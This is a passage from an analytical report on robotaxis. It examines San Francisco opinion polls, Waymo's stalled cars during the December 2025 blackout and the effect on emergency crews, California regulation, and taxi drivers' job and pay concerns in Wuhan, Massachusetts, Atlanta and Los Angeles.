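Net support in San Francisco rose by 45 points, but this doesn't measure the effect of exposure to robotaxis, because no polls appear to exist that track the change over the same period in a comparable city without them. If net support there had also risen, by 30 points, perhaps because people everywhere were reading about a safer Waymo, local factors would explain only 15 of San Francisco's 45 points. If it had fallen by 10 points, the local effect would be 55 points.

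National surveys suggest that opinion of self-driving vehicles improved much more slowly elsewhere. Auto Dealer Today's *Consumers Still Wary of Driverless Tech* (2024) reports that 68% of American drivers surveyed by the motoring organization AAA were afraid of them in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* puts the share at about six in ten a year later. A national change therefore seems unlikely to account for most of San Francisco's. But AAA measured drivers' fear of riding, not voters' willingness to allow a service, so we can't put its numbers into the formula.

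Comparing cities at a single moment also does not show whether contact with robotaxis builds confidence in them. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reported that 36% of people in Austin considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Waymo was already driving without anyone at the wheel in Austin in 2024, earlier than in the other two cities. Contact may have built confidence there, or Waymo may have picked the city most likely to welcome it. In Toronto, where Waymo has no service, residents would allow tests only with a human driver behind the wheel, according to Wilson (2026), in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*. San Franciscans might have said the same before the cars arrived, but nobody seems to have polled them then.

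Even a perfect comparison city could show only that something in San Francisco had raised support, not whether it was Cruise's exit, the new riders or the new mayor. Separating their effects would take frequent polls around each event, ideally of the same people, with riders and non-riders counted separately.

### The death of KitKat

In late October 2025, three months after the second GrowSF poll, a Waymo car ran over a cat named KitKat in the Mission District. He had lived for six years at Randa's Market, a corner store, and neighbors called him the mayor of 16th Street. According to The Washington Times (2025), Waymo said that he "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away" and sent its sympathies to his owner. People built a memorial outside the store, and the story reached Australian television. KQED described KitKat as the face of resistance to robotaxis, AI and the technology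 industry.

Jackie Fielder, who had called in 2023 for a public vote on such experiments, now represented the Mission on the Board of Supervisors. On November 4 she introduced a resolution urging the state to let each county's voters decide whether they wanted driverless cars. In Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025), she complained that corporations were making choices that affected neighborhoods "without our consent". Many of the store's customers said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco supervisor calls for new robotaxi rules* that they would support her.

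The campaign over the cat's death also raised concerns about jobs. Nguyen (2025) reported in *Safety and labor concerns arise following Waymo killing of neighborhood cat* that a local Teamsters leader supported the resolution, arguing that robots don't buy coffee or lunch. GrowSF published an article accusing Fielder of exploiting the death. Transport experts interviewed by Mission Local (2025) thought separate rules for every county would be unwieldy, but agreed that Waymo had to do better to regain the community's trust.

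In the resolution, the city could only ask the state to act, which the state had recently declined to do. KQED's *San Francisco supervisor calls for robotaxi reform after Waymo kills neighborhood cat* (2025) describes a 2024 bill, SB 915, that would have let cities regulate autonomous vehicles. Its sponsors withdrew it after an Assembly committee tried to remove most of its contents. San Francisco's voters therefore had no more direct power to refuse the cars in 2025 than in 2023, even though the majority had shifted from opposing the service to supporting it.

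KitKat's death helps test whether the new support was fragile. One animal's death is very little evidence of how often the cars crash, so people who supported robotaxis because of their safety record had little reason to change their minds. They would have had more reason if the death had exposed a general fault, such as an inability to detect a small child close to the wheels. If support had come mostly from a good mood or a lack of bad news, a popular animal's death might have damaged it badly.

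The Chronicle's poll suggests that support survived. Several months after the death, and after a December blackout in which hundreds of Waymo cars stalled, only 18% of voters had a negative view, and even among progressives fewer than a third did. But the poll can't show whether support had slipped since July 2025, for the same reason that its 42% can't be compared with GrowSF's 67%. GrowSF could have answered that by repeating its own question, but its *July 2026 Poll Results* (2026) reports 662 voters' views on police drones, tasers and housing costs, and nothing on driverless cars.

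## The December 2025 blackout: what the city and the company had learned

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, or 130,000 customers according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes. The state had approved paid driverless service at all hours 28 months earlier. The blackout tested whether emergency services, regulators and Waymo were ready for a citywide emergency, which opinion polls can't measure.

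### Stoppages, not cars

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the CPUC that 829 of its cars operated in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. and had 1,593 "stoppage events" between them. The average was 1.9 per car, but some cars may have stopped many times and others not at all. Many accounts of the evening include a figure of more than 1,500, and some wrongly give it as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, also reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

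The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo argued that the total overstates its cars' effect on traffic, because it may include cars that were waiting in congestion or yielding to another vehicle. But the total leaves out shorter stops, and it counts a three-minute stop the same as an hour-long one.

The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the 1,593 stoppages. SFCTA reported that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, which fits Waymo's percentage, since 4% of 1,593 is just under 64. Some of those cars were already parked out of traffic. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside crews and tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved cars in two other instances. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites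 city records of first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

### Why the cars stopped

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases it also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that the car can safely go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, when it had far fewer cars, as it explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

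For several hours this arrangement worked. Some lights failed as early as noon, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started returning some cars to its depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal. The assistants fell behind, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars, but the city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m.

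Even a modest overload can cause long delays, because the backlog grows for as long as requests arrive faster than people answer them:

Backlog = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for roughly 3,000 cars nationwide, KQED reported, or one for every 43 cars. Waymo has not published how quickly requests arrived or were answered, but if the assistants could answer 100 a minute and 120 arrived, 600 would be waiting after half an hour, and a new one would wait six minutes. Some of the assistants work in the Philippines, which angered city officials, but the same backlog would have delayed answers from Arizona just as much.

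Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, which could also spread the delays. A car can't act on an assistant's answer if the car in front is still waiting for one, so the order in which assistants handle requests matters as well as their speed.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The distinction is not entirely clear, because Waymo had designed the cars to wait for help. Smith argued that a car that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may not qualify as "level 4", the industry's label for cars that are supposed to reach a safe state without human help.

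Nearly all of this explanation comes from Waymo. Smith also suggested the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the assistants' advice. Based on the company's account, a backlog is the most likely cause, but the city could not check that account because Waymo had claimed confidentiality for its detailed reports to the CPUC.

### The effect on emergency crews

San Francisco's firefighters had a procedure for stalled robotaxis. They would first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that failed, they would use the car's outside speaker and microphone to ask a remote company worker to move it. As a last resort, the company could release control so that a firefighter could drive the car away. Waymo (2024) told the county that it had trained 1,765 of the city's first responders and met regularly with the fire, police and emergency departments.

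This preparation suited a single stalled car. On December 20, the firefighters depended on help from a company whose staff were already overwhelmed. SFMTA's filing describes three cases in which Waymo cars hindered the fire department:

- A car blocked traffic near the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it so that more crews could get through.
- A stalled car held up an ambulance on its way to a call near Seventh and Natoma Streets. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
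- A car blocked a unit on its way to a fire in Chinatown, although the city had sent companies two messages telling them to avoid the area. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the first message.

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie finally contacted the company himself. Stalled cars also blocked seven buses or trains, one of them for 41 minutes.

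The hotline had also failed during an emergency on June 8, 2025, so Waymo had six months' warning that this could happen. Dispatchers called it five times that day and spent 38 minutes on the phone, but they got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

The city was careful not to blame Waymo for all of the day's problems. It found 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. That count is probably too low, because staff had more urgent work than reporting stalled cars. But the city could not always distinguish the cars' effects from those of the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most had nothing to do with robotaxis.

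### The hearing on March 2, 2026

Waymo was slow to release the basic figures. On January 9 it declined to tell the CPUC how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it disclosed the number of stoppages in a filing where it also said the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue the commission needed to address.

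Waymo's tone was different in March, when a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned the company. It apologized, and Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, said Waymo took "full responsibility for the communication gaps". The Voice of San Francisco reported that he called the delay in contacting the city unacceptable. He also said Waymo had not stopped the service sooner because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations rather than cancel trips already under way.

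The table shows what city officials wanted and how Waymo responded, based on the accounts by SFCTA and KQED.

| What officials wanted | Waymo's response |
|---|---|
| Fast, reliable answers for emergency staff | More training for hotline staff and a system for handling urgent problems first |
| First responders freed from moving stalled cars | Agreed that the company relied on them too much |
| "Avoid the area" alerts linked directly to Waymo's software | Willing to discuss it, but made no commitment |
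| The number of extra staff hired for emergencies | Said staffing had improved but gave no number |
| How long stalled cars had blocked traffic | Declined to say |

The most useful changes were probably in Waymo's software and control room. The company had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It could also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there would send fewer requests. These changes address the cause of the backlog, whereas extra staff would only let Waymo handle more requests before a backlog formed. But outsiders had to take Waymo's word that the changes would work in a large outage.

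In its February filing, the city asked the state to require each company to have an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet and to test that plan in exercises with local agencies. Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED after the hearing that Waymo's support system was adequate for daily operations but not for a disaster.

### What had changed since 2023

State rules had changed considerably since the fight over permits, but most of the new emergency rules were not yet in force when the power failed.

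| Measure | Main effect | Date and status |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC reporting decision | Defined stoppage events for companies' reports | Adopted November 2024 |
| Assembly Bill 1777 | Set requirements for emergency hotlines and for keeping cars out of emergency zones | Passed in 2024; hotline requirement took effect July 1, 2026 |
| DMV regulations | Put AB 1777 into practice and widened the DMV's powers | Approved April 28, 2026; emergency rules and police notices began July 1 |
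| Senate Bill 1246 | Allows local penalties for long obstructions of emergency crews | Signed September 30, 2026; requires stronger operator support from 2028 |

The reporting decision was an improvement on 2023, when companies did not have to report unplanned stops. By 2025 the CPUC had defined a stoppage, so the stoppages during the blackout could be counted. But the city still couldn't see where the cars had stopped or for how long, which it needed to know.

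Police also gained a way to act on traffic violations. In 2023 they couldn't cite a driverless car for running a red light. Since July 1, 2026, they have been able to send the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), mentions no fine attached to the notice.

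The emergency rules respond more directly to the fire department's complaints from 2023. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an emergency zone, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. These rules took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The state's binding remedy came more than three years after a Cruise car drove into the scene of a fire in January 2023.

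If the rules had applied in December, the 53-minute call would have been a clear violation, and the order to leave the Chinatown fire would have been binding. But such an order doesn't help if the car can't move without advice from a remote assistant who is 600 requests behind. The DMV's announcement lists qualifications and training standards for remote staff, but no minimum number of staff per car.

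SB 1246 allows penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The ambulance delay would have exceeded that threshold. But 30 minutes is a very long time in a fire or a cardiac arrest, and a car that blocked responders for 20 minutes would not trigger the penalty.

San Francisco still has limited power over robotaxis. It can declare emergency zones, its police can issue notices, and SB 1246 adds local penalties. Airports can set conditions for robotaxi pickups on their property. But the city can't limit the number of robotaxis on its streets or decide how many remote assistants a company needs. SFMTA observed that companies cooperate best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending, which suggests that a city that doesn't grant permits has little leverage.

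The April regulations let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size or operating area when public safety requires it. The agency's freeway order of November 2026 limits where Waymo can drive. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), the order followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions after Waymo cars entered construction zones on May 18, and it will last until the company fixes the problem.

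Federal action has been weaker. On July 8, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told developers in a letter that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the agency treated the interference as a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare exception. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). Neither the letter nor the proposal was a binding rule.

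### Why daily service taught so little about a blackout

A company can learn little from ordinary service about how its fleet will cope with a correlated failure, in which many cars fail at once for the same reason. Suppose that each of 829 cars needs remote help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. About eight cars would need help at any moment, and the number would almost never reach 25. If a blackout raised each car's share to 20%, about 166 would need help at once, and even years of normal trips might not have shown whether the company had enough staff to handle them.

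A city also has few chances to learn from rare events. If a blackout this large happened once every five years on average, San Francisco would have had about a 63% chance of getting through the 28 months since the permit vote without one. The fleet kept growing during those months. Waymo had around 200 cars in the city in 2023, so the same blackout that year would have stranded far fewer of them.

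Small failures can even be misleading. Waymo wrote that its confirmation checks had been effective during smaller outages, but in those outages assistants could keep up with the checks. Each one may have made the company more confident in a procedure that would fail in a larger blackout.

People had nonetheless foreseen the problem. Smith and Matt Wansley had called for emergency plans that allowed for overwhelmed remote assistants and robotaxis blocking the road. In late 2024, an advisory committee to the U.S. Department of Transportation recommended planning for emergencies and testing how well transport systems would hold up. Waymo could have simulated thousands of simultaneous requests before the blackout. Such exercises can teach companies and cities more about rare failures than another year of uneventful trips.

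### Was the blackout a useful warning?

Defenders of gradual release can reasonably reply that the failure was survivable and exposed a weakness while Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city rather than many thousands. The city's filing attributes no death or injury to the stalled cars, although it doesn't report what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance. Waymo resumed service in most of the city the next day and soon changed its software. The Chronicle's poll that spring suggests that voters were forgiving. OpenAI's argument for releasing technology in steps depends on people learning from failures like this before the stakes rise.

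Koopman also saw the outage as a warning. In Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), he called it "just a shot across the bow" and said an earthquake would have been a problem. San Francisco has to plan for earthquakes that start fires and block evacuation routes. In such a disaster, a 40-minute delay could lead to many deaths, and a mobile network failure could cut the cars off from remote help.

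On July 4, 2026, three days after the state's emergency rules took effect, Waymo cars got stuck again during the city's fireworks. More than 30 were stranded in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes, and shuttle buses got caught in the jam. This time the cause was crowds and heavy traffic rather than dark signals, as in December, so the fix for blackouts may have worked and still not helped. Waymo seems to have repaired that specific fault faster than it prepared for the general problem of many cars stopping together.

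Waymo answered that it had successfully served other big events, including the Super Bowl and World Cup games. Those successes are evidence that its cars can often cope with crowds, but its success in small outages had not prepared it for a large one. Lurie asked the state to make companies "prove it before you deploy it", Barmann reported. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a robotics expert at George Mason University, had told Reuters in December that companies should face extra permit requirements once their fleets passed a certain size. The DMV's April announcement includes no such requirement, though it does give the agency the power to stop a fleet from growing.

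## Drivers' livelihoods: opposition in Wuhan, Boston and Atlanta

Years of safe driving can show pedestrians that their fear of robotaxis hitting someone was exaggerated. A taxi driver may think the cars are safe and still object because they threaten the driver's income. Smoother trips and lower fares attract riders but make it harder for drivers to compete, and larger fleets take more of their work. Familiarity with robotaxis can therefore reduce fear while drivers' reasons to object get stronger.

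The claim that gradual exposure lets society adapt holds for drivers only if new jobs appear, drivers leave the trade slowly enough to find other work, or someone pays for retraining or lost income.

Drivers who blame robotaxis for lower earnings may still be wrong about the cause, because earnings also fall when fuel costs more or when more people become drivers.

### Cheap rides in Wuhan

Baidu launched Apollo Go in Wuhan in August 2022, and by mid-2024 it was popular enough to alarm local taxi drivers. They petitioned the city's transport authority to limit the service, according to Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers*. A local taxi company wrote in late June that four of its 159 taxis had stopped operating since April because of declining income, and accused robotaxis of "taking jobs from the grass roots".

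Low prices were a major attraction. A CNN report quoted in Human Progress' *Super cheap robotaxi rides spark widespread anxiety in China* put base fares as low as 4 yuan (55 cents), compared with 18 yuan for a taxi with a human driver. Fortune (2024) described a trip of almost 10 kilometers that cost the passenger about 14 yuan, roughly a third of the fare for a premium human-driven taxi. Baidu had discounted the full price of about 40 yuan by almost 26 yuan, or nearly two-thirds. Without the discount, the robotaxi would have cost about as much as the premium taxi, so drivers were competing with a subsidized fare.

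Baidu's fleet in Wuhan was small for the amount of anger it caused. CNN put it at about 500 cars. Sixth Tone reported that the city's transport bureau, responding to online claims of 1,000, put it at 400. Wuhan also had around 17,000 ordinary taxis, or about one hundred for every two or three robotaxis. The robotaxis' heavily discounted rides could hurt drivers who worked the same districts, but they are unlikely to explain a large fall in income across the city.

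Competition from other human drivers is a strong alternative explanation for the loss in Wuhan. China had more than 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers in May 2024, about twice as many as in July 2021, according to NBC New York, and the city of Guiyang had suspended new ride-hailing licenses for six months. Those driver numbers are national, so they don't measure how much of Wuhan's loss came from ride-hailing. The four taxis that went out of service are also hard to interpret without knowing how many normally do so in three months.

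The transport bureau called the local taxi trade "relatively stable". It doesn't appear to have capped the fleet or restricted the discounts, and Baidu still planned to expand to 1,000 cars by the end of the year. In May, Baidu had said that it reported several cases of misinformation about Apollo Go to the police and that more than ten suspects were arrested. Nothing suggests that the suspects were drivers, but the arrests could make anyone more careful about complaining in public, so a later drop in complaints would be poor evidence that drivers had adapted.

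### What people in Wuhan thought of the service

Baidu said that passengers gave Apollo Go an average of 4.9 out of 5 for service quality. *From Trial to Deployment* (Cai and Wang, 2026) provides more independent evidence. Cai and Wang handed out questionnaires at more than 40 of the service's pickup and drop-off points in Wuhan in October 2024, and collected more answers online in March 2025. They discarded responses that took less than seven minutes, which left 336.

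| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis are safe to use | 66% | 30% | 5% |
| I would keep using them often if fares matched or slightly exceeded taxi fares | 36% | 29% | 34% |
| I support government funding to promote them | 78% | 18% | 4% |
| Current laws and oversight are insufficient | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The abstract describes the respondents as actual users, but only 60% had ridden in an Apollo Go car. More than 80% were between 20 and 39, and the researchers found many of them at robotaxi stops. The two-thirds figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people in Wuhan considered the cars safe. The answers do show that people could trust the cars and still want stricter oversight.

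The answers about price matter most for drivers. If only 36% would keep riding often at taxi prices, drivers lost some of their work in 2024 because of subsidized fares rather than automation, and that work might come back if the subsidy ended. But people don't always accurately predict what they would do at a different price.

Cai and Wang also concluded from a statistical model that cost sensitivity was the strongest influence on choosing a robotaxi, but the evidence for this is weak. The t-value, which compares the size of an estimate with its uncertainty, was 0.44, and researchers usually want about 2 before they treat an effect as different from zero. The measure of cost sensitivity also relies mainly on the statement about taxi fares, so a high score means a person cares *less* about cost.

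Drivers are underrepresented in the survey. Only about 20% of the ride-hailing drivers whom the researchers approached took part, compared with about 50% of other people, because the drivers saw Apollo Go as a direct competitor. None of the 25 statements mentioned drivers' jobs, so the survey is not evidence against the taxi drivers' complaint. They objected to losing customers, and a service that riders find safe and cheap would draw those customers away.

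### Massachusetts: opposition before the first driverless ride

Drivers in Massachusetts organized against robotaxis before any company could offer driverless rides there. In June 2025, unions rallied at the State House against legislation that would have opened the state to the cars. Worcester Business Journal's *Union pushes back against bill blocking municipalities from banning autonomous cars* reports that the legislation would also have stopped towns from banning them. In The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* (2025), Darlene Lombos, president of the Greater Boston Labor Council, estimated that robotaxis would displace about 70,000 app-based drivers, along with tens of thousands of Teamsters. That is roughly the number of app-based drivers in the whole state, so the 70,000 figure is an upper limit that would be reached only if all of them lost their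 work.

A proposed Boston ordinance would keep driverless cars off the city's streets until officials had studied the effect on drivers' employment and set permit rules. Claims Journal (2025) reported that even then, each car would need a human safety operator on board. An advisory committee that included several unions would recommend whether to allow the cars, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine.

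The Daily Upside's *Boston Wages War on Waymo* quotes Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher complaining that Boston would be banning driverless cars "based entirely on vibes". This is unfair because the proposal begins with a study, but the ordinance would require a human operator regardless of the study's results.

In an October press release, the Teamsters (2025) called driverless vehicles a threat to both public safety and workers' livelihoods. A good enough crash record would address the safety argument for requiring a human operator, but not the jobs argument. The operator's wages are the main cost that a robotaxi is supposed to save, so a company that has to pay someone to sit in every car has little reason to replace taxi drivers.

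This kind of rule might protect jobs without protecting incomes. Minneapolis considered a similar rule that would have required companies to pay their "safety monitors" at least a minimum wage (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*, 2026), so a driver who became a monitor could have earned less than before. The council passed the ordinance, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and an attempt to override his veto failed in October 2026 (FOX 9, *Driverless rideshares*, 2026).

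Massachusetts drivers gained influence in May 2026, when the state certified the App Drivers Union, the country's first union of ride-hailing drivers. MASSterList's *Healey scores union points, hails App Drivers Union* describes Governor Maura Healey celebrating with members on the State House steps while one of them held a "Waymo Keep Out" sign behind her. Healey, who was running for reelection, declined to take a position on driverless cars.

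By then the governor's office may already have given the union what it wanted. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) cites Boston Globe reporting that the office had dropped a provision to legalize driverless ride services from an economic development bill that spring. It did so after Eric Paley, the economic development secretary and an early investor in Uber, met labor leaders. Mark Fagan, a transportation consultant who teaches at Harvard, described unions as "a pretty substantial voting bloc".

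The unions have blocked driverless service so far, but they have not won a law that requires human operators. The state senate's bill on the subject went to a study order on July 31, 2026 (FastDemocracy, *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles*, 2025), which in Massachusetts usually ends a bill's chances for the session. In October 2025 the chair of the Boston committee reviewing the ordinance said it needed more work before a vote, and the council doesn't appear to have voted on it since. A year later, drivers' unions were still rallying against Waymo in neighboring Cambridge, where several groups testified about economic and safety risks (Petersen, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*, 2026).

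In February 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a plan to allow robotaxis outside New York City. *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*, in Transport Topics, reports that a taxi workers' group had opposed the plan over job losses. Waymo's permit to test eight cars in the city lapsed on March 31, and the mayor did not seem eager to revive it, according to Zipper (2026) in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*.

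These decisions are good evidence that people can refuse robotaxis, at least while companies still need permission to start. They are not evidence of whether exposure to robotaxis changes people's opinions, because most residents have never shared a street with a driverless car.

### Has Waymo lowered pay in Atlanta?

Waymo launched in Atlanta in June 2025 through a partnership with Uber, whose app offers passengers both robotaxis and human drivers. In August 2026 the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union told the city council that drivers had reported lower pay, longer waits between rides and fewer fares since the launch.

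The union has little evidence for this. Its representative, Liza Ramsey, acknowledged in Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) that it has no aggregated data, only anecdotes and screenshots of earnings that members share in a WhatsApp group. Drivers are more likely to post a screenshot if their pay has fallen. Ramsey also said that higher costs for gas, insurance and maintenance could have contributed. One driver at a protest told WSB-TV (2026) that his income had fallen by 40% since 2020, but Waymo was not in Atlanta for most of that time.

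Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has said the opposite: that drivers on the platform in Atlanta and Austin, another city with Waymo, are "making more money". Axios cites no figures for this, and Uber has a commercial interest in the partnership. Khosrowshahi also said that Uber was recruiting fewer drivers in those cities, partly to protect the earnings of the people already driving. Fewer recruits could make both accounts partly true, as a simple formula shows:

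Trips per driver = total trips × (1 − robotaxis' share of trips) ÷ number of drivers

Suppose 100 drivers share 1,000 trips a day, or ten each. If robotaxis take 10% of the trips, each driver is left with nine. If ten drivers then leave and Uber doesn't replace them, the remaining 90 are back to ten each. Uber could truthfully report that earnings per driver had held steady, even though human drivers had lost a tenth of the work. Robotaxis may also attract new customers and increase total trips, in which case human drivers would lose less.

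Figures from other cities support the union more than Uber. The Rideshare Guy's *Data Shows Robotaxis Are Already Cutting Into Driver Pay* cites an analysis by Gridwise, which tracks gig drivers' earnings. Over a year, hourly pay fell by 3.8% to 6.9% in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix, but rose by 1.0% in markets without robotaxis. The Austin figure contradicts Khosrowshahi, unless he was referring to a different period or measure of pay.

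The comparison can't prove that robotaxis caused the difference, because the four cities may differ from the rest of the country in their pay rules, number of new drivers or demand for rides. Waymo had already operated in Phoenix for years, so a fall there in a single year would have to come from the growth of its fleet rather than its arrival. The comparison also did not include Atlanta among the four cities.

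Uber could use its own records to help settle whether robotaxis lowered drivers' pay. Cook reports in *Waymo's First Year in Atlanta Draws Riders, Concerns From Drivers* that Waymo's service area in Atlanta covers 65 square miles. If robotaxis lowered pay, hourly earnings after June 2025 should have fallen further inside that area than outside it. The gap might understate the harm, since drivers can move to the suburbs and compete for fares there, but it would be far better evidence than screenshots or a remark on a podcast. The union has asked for more data reporting.

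Atlanta's drivers have less power than those in Massachusetts, although they say they are already losing income. Georgia law broadly permits autonomous vehicles, so the city can't grant some of the union's requests, which include a cap on the number of robotaxis. A group's influence seems to depend more on state law and on whether the cars have already arrived than on how much its members have lost.

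### Public expectations of job losses

Many people who don't drive for a living expect robotaxis to eliminate jobs. In a 2026 study, Behram Wali of the University of California San Diego analyzed the answers of 4,631 American adults. About 85% expected widespread use of driverless vehicles to cause job losses among ride-hailing and delivery workers. About 46% thought it would widen the gap between richer and poorer Americans, and about 6% thought it would narrow the gap.

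HealthDay (2026) notes that these answers date from late 2021. Only the Phoenix area had public driverless service then, so nearly everyone was answering about a technology they had never seen. The results can't show what Americans think after several years of robotaxi service, though some news reports in 2026 presented them as current opinion.

KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* reports that people who were more aware of driverless cars were more willing to ride in them, but also more likely to expect harm to jobs and equality. The same was true of people with more education and higher incomes. Knowing more about the cars could make people comfortable riding in them without giving them a reason to expect fewer job losses, which fits the distinction between fear and material interest. But Wali compared different people at one point in time, so the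 study doesn't establish that awareness changed anyone's mind.

Wali concluded that raising awareness "alone cannot address the fundamental employment and economic concerns", and recommended retraining programs and stronger social safety nets.

### Who would pay drivers to adjust?

No city or state appears to have compensated or retrained drivers for work lost to robotaxis. By the summer of 2026 several American cities were discussing it:

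- In Atlanta, the union wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for a "driver transition fund".
- In Portland, Oregon, a council committee discussed charging companies for driver retraining. Councilor Mitch Green warned in OPB's *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (2026) that "the fees are going to be large".
- In Washington, D.C., the council was considering a workforce fund and a per-mile tax, along with a cap on fleet size, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

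Waymo has offered to create a $20 million fund for displaced drivers, and argues that its growth will create new jobs supporting the cars. It would take time to find out whether there are enough of those jobs and whether they suit former drivers.

The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* cites a World Economic Forum estimate that retraining a displaced worker costs $24,000 on average. At that price, Waymo's fund would retrain about 830 people. The union's plan for Atlanta would raise $500,000 to $1 million per million rides, enough to retrain about 21 to 42 drivers. Retraining all 70,000 app-based drivers in Massachusetts would cost about $1.7 billion, though many would never need it. A per-ride fee would at least raise more money as robotaxis take more of the work, whereas a fixed fund would have to be split among more drivers.

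Cities may not be able to impose such terms. San Diego's transit board filed a protest with the CPUC to gain some local control over Waymo's service. City councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera objected that the cars "literally replace people". The service has since opened.

Uber's slower recruitment seems to be the only adjustment a company has made for drivers. It protects current drivers but leaves fewer openings for new ones, and it works only if robotaxis take over no faster than drivers leave. If a fifth of a city's drivers quit every year for their own reasons and nobody replaced them, robotaxis could take up to a fifth of the work in the first year without leaving the remaining drivers with fewer trips. If robotaxis took half the work, the remaining drivers would have fewer trips even with no new recruits.

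## Los Angeles and the United States as a whole: riders and non-riders

The rise in support among San Francisco voters could be an early sign of a national change or a local exception. Los Angeles is a good first place to check because Waymo's cars run there too.

### Los Angeles

The University of Southern California's LABarometer survey (2026) covered 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February 20 and May 10, 2026. Only 5% had used a robotaxi in the past year, while about 28% had used a ride-hailing service with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft. Respondents also rated how safe they felt in each kind of transport, and the table gives the share who answered "safe" or "very safe".

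| Transport | Safe from accidents or injuries | Safe from harassment or crime |
|---|---|---|
| Private vehicle | 27% | Highest of the five |
| Metro | 23% | 6% |
| Bus | 19% | 12% |
| Uber or Lyft | 12% | 17% |
| Robotaxi | 9% | 23% |

Robotaxis came last for safety from accidents, with only 9% of people giving them a good rating, though their three-point gap with Uber and Lyft could be due to chance. The other 91% don't necessarily consider the cars dangerous, since only 27% gave even private vehicles a good rating. It is also unclear whether people distrust Waymo's software or the human drivers around it.

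These ratings don't match the crash record. The insurance institute's four-city study, which included Los Angeles, found far fewer crashes per mile for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. If residents had based their ratings on that record, robotaxis should have scored clearly above Uber and Lyft.

Respondents felt safer from harassment and crime in robotaxis than in any other type of transport except a private vehicle, and women account for almost all of the lead over Uber and Lyft. Among women, 21% felt safe from harassment in a robotaxi, compared with 13% in a car with a hired driver. Among men, the figures were 25% and 23%. Few respondents had ridden in a robotaxi, but people can tell without riding in one that there is no driver to harass them. Accident rates are much harder for non-riders to judge.

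The survey didn't ask whether the county should allow robotaxis, so its results can't be compared directly with the San Francisco polls. A San Franciscan could support the service without rating it "very safe", so the two places may differ less than GrowSF's 67% and this survey's 9% suggest.

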